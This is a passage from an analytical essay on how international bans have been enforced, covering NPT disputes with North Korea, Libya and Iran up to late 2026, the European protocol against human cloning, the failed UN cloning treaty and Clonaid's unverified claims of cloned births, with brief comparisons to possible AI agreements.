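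In 2009 the Council tried to discourage other states from withdrawing as North Korea had. It committed to addressing any future notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed as a party. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear goods from a state that withdraws. These steps fill some of the gaps in Article X, but any Council action would still depend on its permanent members agreeing.

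The permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on North Korea for about a decade. China and Russia voted for successive rounds of sanctions, which covered most of North Korea's exports by the end of 2017. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access since 2009 and that the country had finished the outside of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant by late October 2026. Experts told the paper that North Korea wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to the sanctions.

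### Libya gives up its programme

Libya, a member of the NPT since 1975, also bought centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network. In March 2003 it approached Britain and began secret talks with the British and American governments. In October the two governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams flew out the most sensitive equipment, and the IAEA checked what Libya had declared. The IAEA's board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, but praised its cooperation and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only.

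The American invasion of Iraq began in the same month as Libya's approach. Supporters of the invasion credited it with frightening Gaddafi, and it may have hurried his decision, but he already had good reasons to make it. Libya had been trying since the 1990s to escape sanctions over its role in terrorism, and had held secret talks with American officials in 1999. Its centrifuge programme was also making little progress.

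Libya's bargain looked worse in 2011, when rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of NATO aircraft. NATO intervened because of his attacks on the rebellion, not over nuclear weapons, but North Korea said at the time that the West had tricked Libya into disarming in order to attack it.

### Iran's hidden sites and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret did not clearly break Iran's safeguards agreement, because the late reporting deadline that had helped Iraq still applied to Iran. But inspectors then learned that Iran had broken the agreement by hiding uranium imports and enrichment experiments for many years.

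Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment temporarily, and the IAEA's board delayed action. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work. The Council ordered Iran to stop and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months after the board's finding. This was much faster than in North Korea's case because Russia and China were willing to vote for limited penalties.

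Iran kept adding centrifuges under UN sanctions. The United States and Europe then imposed much heavier sanctions on its oil sales and banks. In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Germany and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under the plan, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol. The American government estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the Security Council ended its sanctions, and the United States and Europe lifted many of their own.

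IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway, arguing that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The NPT did not prohibit this because the deal was a separate political arrangement that the Senate had never ratified. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. By June 2026 it was still the only non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT that had enriched uranium to that level, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

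### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they created a procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", to restore the old sanctions without risking a veto. Any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep the deal. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. In effect, one Western power could restore the sanctions alone.

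The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the Council's other members rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, triggered the procedure in August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the sanctions relief, and Western governments hold that the old sanctions returned in September.

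Russia and China say that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had no right to use the procedure. They also hold that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, taking the matter off the Council's agenda. Britain maintains in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions bind every UN member. No court has settled the dispute, so each government applies the reading of the law it prefers.

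Snapback restored the sanctions, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate, which required an ordinary vote. Russia and China vetoed the mandate on 17 September 2026, although eleven members were in favour (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The United States then announced that it would work with other countries to set up a monitoring panel outside the UN, as it had done for North Korea in 2024. Such a panel can publish evidence of smuggling, but it has no authority over governments that deny the sanctions exist.

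### The strikes and the missing stockpile

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully since 2019 over nuclear material at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. These dates come from an IAEA report printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

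On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the director general, replied that a country cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for restoring inspections. On 20 November the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

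The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. They gave themselves until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions, but missed the deadline, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

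Before June 2025 the agency knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was, but it has been unable to check the material for about 18 months. The stockpile includes some 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Inspectors have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced shortly before the first strikes. Since the February 2026 attack, they have been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

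The agency concludes in its report of 13 November 2026 that it cannot rule out diversion, but this is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The uranium may be under rubble at the bombed sites, or Iran may have moved some of it to a hidden plant, and inspectors can't tell which.

Iran gives two reasons for refusing access. Its ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran also argues that inspections would help identify targets for another attack while the United States is openly threatening one. Unexploded bombs or collapsed tunnels could justify delay at some sites, but they don't explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of declared sites that weren't bombed, or why it has sent no written account of its stockpile. Fear of helping an attacker could explain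 both, but a government with something to hide could equally give that reason.

### The 2026 review conference

The war dominated the NPT's eleventh review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Diplomats from 130 states attended. These conferences decide by consensus, so in practice one country can block a final document.

By the last week of the conference, the draft was down to eight pages. Its fifteenth paragraph declared that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected this and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put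 the text forward because he saw there was no consensus. He said other sections had also caused difficulties, but called the paragraph on Iran a very important reason for the failure.

It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. This would make agreement easier, but a conference would do little to review compliance if it avoided the most serious current dispute about it.

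Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the treaty. That may be too strong, since a final document would not have changed anyone's legal duties and the treaty remains in force without one. Delegates also voiced broad support for the treaty throughout. But the failures show that the parties can no longer agree in public on who is breaking it, which makes it harder to organise pressure on a violator.

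### The September referral and the threat to leave

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China opposed even putting the subject on the agenda, but eleven members outvoted them, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). Russia and China could not veto the agenda, but they could veto any new penalty. The board had last reported Iran in 2006, and the Council had acted within months. In 2026 the permanent members were divided. The United States had bombed Iran twice in less than a year, while Russia and China backed Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors until the attacks and threats end.

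Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's defence doctrine and its membership of the treaty, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament would urgently pass a bill once the country's leaders decided to leave (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Iran has not given notice and remains a party. Russia, its most useful defender on the Council, has said it does not want Iran to leave.

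Iran would have a better case for leaving under Article X than North Korea had. Attacks on nuclear plants are plainly related to the subject of the treaty, and a government could reasonably call them a threat to its supreme interests. But for now Iran may gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving, because it would lose its strongest legal argument, that it has a member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Even after it left, Western governments would say that the restored UN sanctions forbid it to enrich uranium.

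Neither side had moved much by early December. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks. According to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*, Trump said Washington was no longer seeking a deal and wanted a long-term end to the war. On 5 December Araghchi said talks were possible if the United States was serious. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed recognising Iran's right to enrich uranium to a low level under inspection. 24ur's *Guterres nakazal pot do dogovora* quotes him as saying that the NPT permits enrichment up to 3.75 percent, but the treaty contains no such limit. He may have been thinking of the 3.67 percent limit in the 2015 deal.

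### The case that force upheld the treaty

In the nearly 23 years between the exposure of Natanz and the first strikes, the board twice found Iran in breach and the Council repeatedly ordered it to stop enriching uranium, yet Iran built up enough material for about ten bombs. North Korea went through the same procedure, was not attacked, and now has nuclear weapons. Iran has not tested one, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of it repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. If the treaty's purpose is to prevent new nuclear powers, the strikes may have served that purpose by destroying much of Iran's known ability to enrich uranium.

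This argument leaves out the years when a negotiated settlement was working. Under the 2015 deal, Iran had a small stock of low-enriched uranium that inspectors could measure. Iran produced its 60 percent material after the United States withdrew in 2018. Supporters of the withdrawal reply that the deal's limits would have expired and that Iran chose to enrich far beyond any civilian need. Both points are true, but they don't show that the deal had failed by 2018.

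It is also hard to know whether force succeeded. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but 440 kilograms of uranium is small enough to move by lorry. Most of the enrichment work is already done, so a hidden plant could finish it with relatively few machines. Iran has fewer known machines than before the strikes, but nobody outside the country can now locate with confidence the large stockpile that inspectors could previously see. Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor in 1981 also looked like a success, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme that inspectors missed for years.

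The NPT does not authorise anyone to use force. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and the Council did not permit the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Arms Control Association calls them illegal. Israel, which started them, is not a party to the NPT. The strikes may have helped to keep Iran from getting a bomb, but calling them enforcement of the NPT suggests a legal authority they lacked. The distinction matters for AI because some proposals would allow force against a forbidden project.

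### The case that membership no longer protects

Comparing three states suggests the opposite lesson. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked. Libya gave up its programme, and its government fell eight years later. Iran stayed in the treaty and admitted inspectors, and two nuclear-armed states bombed the inspected sites. Iran's representative made part of this argument at the UN on 1 October 2026, in a speech printed in Kayhan's *قدردانی ایران از وتوی چین و روسیه علیه سوءاستفاده آمریکا*. He said the attacks had damaged trust in the whole inspection system, while Israel stayed outside the treaty and kept Western support.

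Inspection also carries a military risk for a country that fears attack. The country must tell the agency where its plants are and how they work, and the agency reports to a board on which the United States sits. Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Even without a leak, accurate declarations can help an attacker choose targets.

The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues instead that openness is the surest protection against attack and that no clause of the NPT lets a country suspend inspections in protest. The board had also found Iran in breach the day before the first strikes, and Iran had enriched uranium to a level that no other non-nuclear member had reached. Most members have no uranium enriched to that level and no enemy planning to bomb them, so they can infer little about their own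 safety from Iran's experience.

The comparison with North Korea and Libya is also weaker than it seems. North Korea could shell Seoul long before it had a nuclear weapon, which made attacking it very dangerous, and it had China as an ally. Libya's government fell to a rebellion, and its nuclear programme had been too far from a bomb to deter anyone.

Still, compliance is reassuring only if the potential attacker accepts the inspectors' judgement. The board's finding of June 2025 did not authorise an attack, and Israel and the United States decided for themselves when Iran had become too dangerous. A government with a powerful enemy and no nuclear-armed ally could reasonably worry that complying with inspections would not prevent an attack. It might conclude that the most dangerous position is to be close to a bomb without having one. That could persuade it to stay well away from enrichment,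 or to build a weapon quickly and in secret.

No other member has announced that it is leaving because of the strikes. That is mildly reassuring, but only 18 months have passed, and Iran hid its early nuclear work for much longer. The lesson that membership does not protect a country from attack seems most likely to influence the few governments that already fear one, and inspectors most need those governments' cooperation.

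Countries can reduce this fear by promising not to attack each other's nuclear sites. India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, signed such an agreement in 1988 and have exchanged lists of their installations every January since 1992. Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty contains a similar promise among its members, but the NPT does not. In November 2026 Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA board that full inspections could resume only with credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Israel National News. The United States and its European allies replied that Iran must let the inspectors return first.

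## 1997 to 2005: Europe's ban on human cloning and the failed United Nations treaty

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. International rules on human cloning followed much faster than nuclear rules had, but with far less enforcement. By mid-January 1998, UNESCO had adopted a declaration against cloning people, and 19 European countries had signed a treaty against it.

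UNESCO could act quickly because it had been drafting a declaration on the human genome since 1993. Its bioethics committee went through nine versions, according to Tober (2006) in *Towards an International Convention Against Human Reproductive Cloning*. The committee wanted lasting principles, not rules about techniques that might soon be out of date, so it singled out only one practice, reproductive cloning. Some states wanted to ban inheritable changes to human genes as well, but others refused. UNESCO's member states adopted the declaration by acclamation on 11 November 1997. Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as an example of practices that violate human dignity and "shall not be permitted". The drafters made the declaration non-binding because they expected states to resist legal duties on such a sensitive subject. They hoped that national laws, and perhaps a treaty, would follow.

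The Council of Europe's members had already spent years negotiating its *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), which opened for signature on 4 April, about six weeks after the news of Dolly. The convention does not mention cloning, but it allows members to add protocols, which are shorter treaties on particular subjects. Members could therefore ban cloning without negotiating a new convention, and the protocol was ready to sign in Paris on 12 January 1998. It probably also helped that no government had a cloning programme to protect.

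A week before the ceremony, a Chicago physicist named Richard Seed announced that he would clone a child within two years. He was not a doctor and had no institutional backing, according to the Associated Press' *European countries sign ban on human cloning*.

### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", living or dead. The word "seeking" means that even a failed attempt breaks the rule.

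The protocol counts two people as genetically identical if they share "the same nuclear gene set". A child cloned by nuclear transfer would get nearly all its genes from the donor's nucleus, and a few from the mitochondria (energy-producing structures) of an egg that might come from someone else. Without the word "nuclear", a cloner could have argued that the child was not genetically identical to anyone. The phrase "gene set" allows for small mutations that arise as an embryo grows, which make even natural twins slightly different. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) adds that the ban covers splitting an embryo to make twins on purpose, but not infertility treatment that happens to result in twins.

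This definition may have a gap, because someone who altered a gene in the donor's cell before cloning it could argue that the child had a different gene set. Article 13 of the parent convention would probably still prohibit the procedure, since it forbids interventions meant to change the genes of a person's descendants.

Article 2 rules out exceptions. The parent convention lets governments restrict many of its protections for reasons such as public health, crime prevention or the rights of other people, but none of these reasons can justify cloning. A government therefore cannot allow it on the ground that an infertile couple has a right to a child. The explanatory report's main objection is that cloning treats the child as an instrument of someone else's plans and lets someone else choose the child's genes in advance. It adds that cloning would be wrong even in an imagined case where the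 child was not used this way.

The protocol does not define "human being", and the explanatory report leaves the definition to each country's law. When the Netherlands signed in May 1998, it declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born. On the Dutch reading, a scientist who clones an embryo to harvest its stem cells is not seeking to create a human being, so Article 1 does not apply. A country whose law treats an embryo as a human being would have to read Article 1 as a ban on research cloning.

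Tober concludes that the protocol and its parent convention effectively prohibit only reproductive cloning. This seems right about Article 1 of the protocol, but Article 18 of the convention also prohibits creating human embryos for research. A country must ratify the convention to ratify the protocol, so a party to the protocol that wants to permit research cloning must either have made a reservation to Article 18 or argue that nuclear transfer does not produce an embryo. The Netherlands decided not to ratify the convention because it limits embryo research, and so has not ratified the protocol either.

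### Enforcement by national courts

The convention's rules on enforcement also apply to the protocol. Each party must provide "appropriate sanctions" and courts that can stop a violation at short notice, but the text sets no minimum penalty. The Council's secretary general can ask a government to explain how its law carries out the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights can give an advisory opinion on what the text means if a party's government or the committee in charge of the convention asks for one.

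No agency looks for illegal cloning, and no international inspector can enter a clinic. The protocol sets no penalty for a government that never passes the necessary law. A party can leave at any time without giving a reason, whereas the NPT requires a departing state to explain its decision to the Security Council.

These arrangements look weak next to the IAEA's, but IAEA inspectors have to treat governments as suspects, because a government can gain military power by secretly breaking the NPT. A government has no obvious reason to want a cloned child, so the likely offender is a doctor or a private researcher. The police can deal with both if the country has a law against cloning and wants to enforce it.

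National enforcement works less well against people who can move abroad. Seed said that if Congress banned human cloning, he would take his project to Tijuana, Mexico. Neither the United States nor Mexico has joined the protocol. The protocol does not require its parties to prosecute citizens who clone abroad, and it has no equivalent of the NPT's rule on supplying outsiders. Such a rule would be hard to write, because cloning needs human eggs and equipment much like that of an ordinary fertility clinic.

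Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, argued that a ban would be effective only if it was enforceable internationally, because scientists and laboratories can relocate. They drafted a global treaty that would have:

- required criminal laws against starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo
- obliged governments to regulate fertility clinics
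- forbidden reservations
- created a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties.

They also wanted a monitoring body that could publicly name suspected violators, but left the details for later and admitted that this was perhaps the hardest part. The draft's main advantage over the European protocol was that it defined the offence by a specific act, the attempt to start a pregnancy. Governments could have agreed on that without agreeing on when an embryo becomes a human being.

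### Who joined and who stayed out

Twenty-four of the Council of Europe's 46 members are parties to the protocol. Türkiye was the most recent to ratify it, in 2017, according to the Council's chart of November 2025. No party has withdrawn. Denmark, France and San Marino have ratified the parent convention but have signed but not ratified the protocol. The United States, Canada and Japan helped draft the protocol but have not signed it.

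Britain and Germany were the two most prominent European countries that did not sign the protocol. According to the Associated Press, Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too mild. Britain's official explanation was more procedural. Baroness Hayman, a health minister, told the UK Parliament in 1999 that only countries that had signed the convention could sign the protocol, and that Britain had still been consulting on the convention when the protocol opened for signature. She added that the government fully supported the protocol's principles. A more serious obstacle was that British law let scientists create embryos for research, which Article 18 forbids. Britain could have made a reservation to protect its existing law, but not any more permissive laws it might pass later.

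Germany already had a stricter law on embryos, which the Associated Press linked to the memory of Nazi attempts at genetic engineering. German critics also objected that the convention allows some research on people who cannot consent, according to *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* by DRZE, a German reference centre for ethics. DRZE says most ethicists and lawyers reject the wider criticism that the convention departs from human rights. The critics mainly did not want Germany to endorse a lower standard. Joining would not have forced Germany to relax its own rules, because Article 27 lets parties protect people more strictly than the convention requires.

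Both countries ban reproductive cloning in their own law. The number of parties to the protocol therefore understates how much of Europe forbids it.

### The Franco-German proposal and its rival

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. They limited the proposal to reproductive cloning because nearly every government agreed on banning it. German law also banned research cloning, but a treaty that did the same would have lost the support of countries such as Britain. The Assembly set up a committee open to all UN members, and it began discussions in early 2002.

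Later that year the United States, Spain and the Philippines proposed a treaty against all human cloning instead. The Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, could not settle the dispute and put off its decision for a year. Costa Rica then led the campaign for the total ban, with American support, while Belgium led the supporters of the narrow one.

By autumn 2003 the committee had two drafts of instructions for the negotiators who would write the treaty. Costa Rica's draft called for a ban on all human cloning and encouraged governments to prohibit any research on the technique in the meantime. Belgium's draft called for a ban on reproductive cloning and would have required each government to control the other forms through its choice of a ban, a moratorium or regulation.

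On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. Belgium supported the motion because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. Uganda and Spain opposed it, arguing that the matter was too urgent to wait. The United Nations recorded 80 votes in favour and 79 against, with 15 abstentions. Nigeria's representative pointed out that the committee had already tried waiting a year and asked whether it would next wait four years.

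If one supporter had voted the other way, the motion would have failed, but that would not have guaranteed a ban on cloning. The committee would then have voted on instructions to negotiators, and a finished treaty would have needed ratification. Countries that wanted research cloning could have refused to join, and under the consent rule a total ban would not have bound them.

In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer to agreement in autumn 2004. On 19 November the committee gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration based on a text from Italy.

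### The declaration of March 2005

The committee approved the declaration on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records that Belgium tried to replace the main clause on cloning and lost by 55 votes to 52. Belgium did add a reference to UNESCO's Article 11. On 8 March the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent.

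The declaration calls on governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the ...". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case governments should ban all human cloning because all of it violates human dignity. It can also mean "to the extent that", which would let governments decide for themselves which forms violate human dignity and ban only those. The declaration also doesn't specify whether "human life" includes an embryo a few days old.

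Interpretations immediately differed on whether the clause banned cloning for research and medical treatment. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) read the clause as covering cloning for medical treatment. C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human* called the declaration a historic victory for the pro-life cause. South Africa, which abstained, said the wording was deliberately ambiguous and saw no conflict with its own regulated research cloning. Russia voted for the text in committee but hoped that governments would allow research cloning within limits. Britain voted against it because the clause could amount to a call for a total ban.

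The votes poorly reflected what countries thought about cloning. Norway and Canada prohibited both research and reproductive cloning at home, yet voted against the declaration. Norway's representative saw little merit in a non-binding text without consensus. France and Germany had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2002 but voted against the declaration after a change of government in 2004. Many Islamic countries abstained, in line with their organisation's position that the decision should have been unanimous.

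Of the UN's 191 members, 84 voted for the declaration, a majority of those voting but only 44 percent of the membership. Costa Rica's ambassador said this majority gave it "undeniable moral and political authority". Germany's representative had complained after the committee vote that fewer than half the members were in favour, and hoped for an end to "anarchy over human cloning". Several countries that permitted research cloning, including Britain, China, India and Japan, said the declaration would not change their policies.

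### The case for banning all human cloning

Many supporters of a total ban believed that an embryo is a human life. The American representative argued that nobody should create a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit. If an embryo has the same moral status as a child, no medical benefit could justify research cloning. But governments disagreed about that status, and a vote could not settle their disagreement.

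A more practical argument, which does not depend on the status of embryos, is that research cloning would improve the technique and leave laboratories with stocks of cloned embryos. The main step left in producing a cloned child would be to place an embryo in a womb, which a doctor can do quickly and in private. The authorities might find out only after the pregnancy had begun, and few governments would then want to force a woman to end it. The Acheson-Lilienthal group reasoned similarly in 1946. It proposed that an international authority, not individual countries, should run all dangerous nuclear activities, because inspectors would struggle to judge what national owners intended.

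This argument has some merit. Annas and colleagues, whose draft left research cloning legal, accepted that countries permitting it would have to regulate fertility clinics to keep cloned embryos out of them. They suggested that these countries could ban the freezing of cloned embryos and forbid fertility doctors to make or possess them. Such rules would make implantation harder without ending the research, but would work only in countries able to supervise their clinics.

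Some developing countries feared exploitation. Each attempt at nuclear transfer requires a human egg, and collecting eggs poses medical risks to women. Nigeria's representative warned that the millions of embryos needed for cloning experiments would come from developing countries. Ethiopia wanted the money for cloning research to go toward treating HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Governments could have addressed much of the danger to women by regulating how laboratories obtain eggs, but many poor countries would have struggled to enforce such rules.

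### The case for banning only reproductive cloning

Supporters of the narrow ban hoped that stem cells from cloned embryos would lead to new treatments. Britain's representative spoke of benefits for millions of people. These benefits were still speculative in 2005, but a total ban would have stopped scientists from finding out whether they were real.

They also argued that countries should decide questions of belief for themselves. Singapore's representative said no state should impose its values on others, and that opponents of medical research had "hijacked" a widely shared wish to ban reproductive cloning. A country that approved of cloning children could have used the same argument against a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but no such country spoke up, which is why a treaty limited to that ban seemed within reach.

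### Why agreement on the narrow ban was not enough

Governments had to choose between a narrow treaty, a total one and no treaty at all. In simplified form, the two camps ranked these as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the narrow ban | Ban on reproductive cloning | No treaty | Ban on all cloning |
| Supporters of the total ban | Ban on all cloning | No treaty | Ban on reproductive cloning |

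Both camps wanted reproductive cloning to be illegal, but each preferred no treaty to the other's. Supporters of the narrow ban could already outlaw reproductive cloning at home, so a treaty that stopped their research would have left them worse off.

Supporters of the total ban rejected a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, even though they abhorred the practice, partly because banning only implantation would have implied that research cloning was acceptable and that scientists should destroy the embryos they made. A narrow treaty would also have dealt with the prospect of cloned babies, which alarmed the public most, and so made a later treaty on research cloning less likely. They linked the two issues in the hope of using the agreement on reproductive cloning to win a ban on research cloning as well.

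Neither camp could make the other give way. Supporters of the narrow ban could win a postponement, if only by one vote, and could refuse to join a total ban. Supporters of the total ban had enough votes to prevent the committee from agreeing on a narrow one. Belgium's draft offered a compromise by requiring some control of research cloning, but this was no concession to governments that regarded research cloning as killing, because regulating it also meant permitting it.

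The NPT's negotiators had faced a similar problem, because India and others wanted to link non-proliferation to disarmament. The negotiators settled for a vague promise of disarmament talks, which many countries accepted because they feared nuclear-armed neighbours. Countries had no such fear of neighbours that allowed cloning, so neither camp in the cloning negotiations had much to lose by holding out.

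The same dispute blocked a federal law in the United States. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, but the Senate passed neither bill. Bills to ban only reproductive cloning also failed, even though both sides opposed cloning to create a child.

A ban that almost everyone supports can therefore fail if its supporters attach a disputed ban to it, and agreements on advanced AI face the same risk. But a narrow ban also has a weakness if it permits nearly all the steps towards the forbidden result, as the NPT does by allowing uranium enrichment. How far to extend a ban depends on how easily someone could take the last step unnoticed and how many countries would refuse to join a wider ban.

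The Council of Europe had partly avoided the dispute by letting each country define "human being" for itself. Countries that disagreed about embryos could therefore sign the same ban, though its meaning could differ from country to country. The UN declaration was also ambiguous, but it did not make clear that each government could interpret it for itself. Countries that allowed research cloning feared that their opponents would later cite it as a call for a total ban, and several voted against it for that reason.

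## 2002 to 2026: why no cloned child has been confirmed

On 27 December 2002, while UN delegates were still arguing about a treaty, the company Clonaid announced that it had cloned a child. Its chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, told a press conference in Hollywood, Florida, that a girl named Eve had been born the day before, outside the United States. Boisselier was also a bishop in the Raëlian movement, a religion that regards cloning as a first step towards immortality. She presented no mother, child or DNA sample.

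A laboratory could have checked the claim by comparing the child's DNA with the donor's. Clonaid let Michael Guillen, a former science editor at ABC News, choose independent experts for a test, then withdrew the offer. It said the parents feared losing the baby because a Florida lawyer, Bernard Siegel, had asked a court to appoint a guardian for her. Boisselier testified under oath in January 2003 that the child was in Israel, and the judge dismissed the case because a Florida court had no authority over a child there. By February Clonaid was claiming five births, and it has never supplied evidence for any of them.

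Boisselier told the BBC that Clonaid had made hundreds of cloned embryos and tried to start pregnancies in ten women, two of whom had given birth. One birth for every five women would be a better rate than specialists have since achieved with monkeys. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Clonaid's laboratory in 2001 and found good equipment but inadequate research records, kept by a graduate student who was extracting eggs from the ovaries of slaughtered cows.

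### How would-be cloners moved between countries

Clonaid began in 1997 as a company registered in the Bahamas. Its laboratory was a rented room in a former high school in Nitro, West Virginia, and the money came from a former state legislator who wanted to clone his dead baby son. After the FDA inspected the laboratory, he agreed not to clone his son in the United States, and Clonaid said it was working abroad. Its South Korean affiliate claimed a pregnancy in July 2002, and prosecutors raided the affiliate's offices after the announcement about Eve. South Korea passed a law against reproductive cloning in 2003. Boisselier also proposed a laboratory on Brazilian Island, a river island that both Brazil and Uruguay claim.

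When Clonaid said that a Dutch couple had had a cloned baby, a health ministry official told Reuters that the Netherlands forbade human cloning but not the birth of a clone. A couple could therefore have started the pregnancy abroad and come home for the delivery.

Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori in Italy and Panayiotis Zavos in the United States, announced in 2001 that they would clone children for infertile couples. That November an English court ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, and Antinori showed interest in working there. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

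Antinori said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, and in 2009 that three cloned children were living in eastern Europe. He offered no proof. Zavos, who had split from him, said in 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, but she did not become pregnant. In 2009 he said he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women at a secret laboratory, probably in the Middle East, without producing a lasting pregnancy. Other scientists could not verify this either, but the failure he reported is plausible. If each embryo had a 2 percent chance of becoming a baby, there would be about an 80 percent chance that all 11 would fail.

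These laws pushed the work out of well-regulated fertility clinics, which had the most skilled staff, and into places where few specialists would go, though they did not make anyone give up the idea.

### A patchwork of national laws

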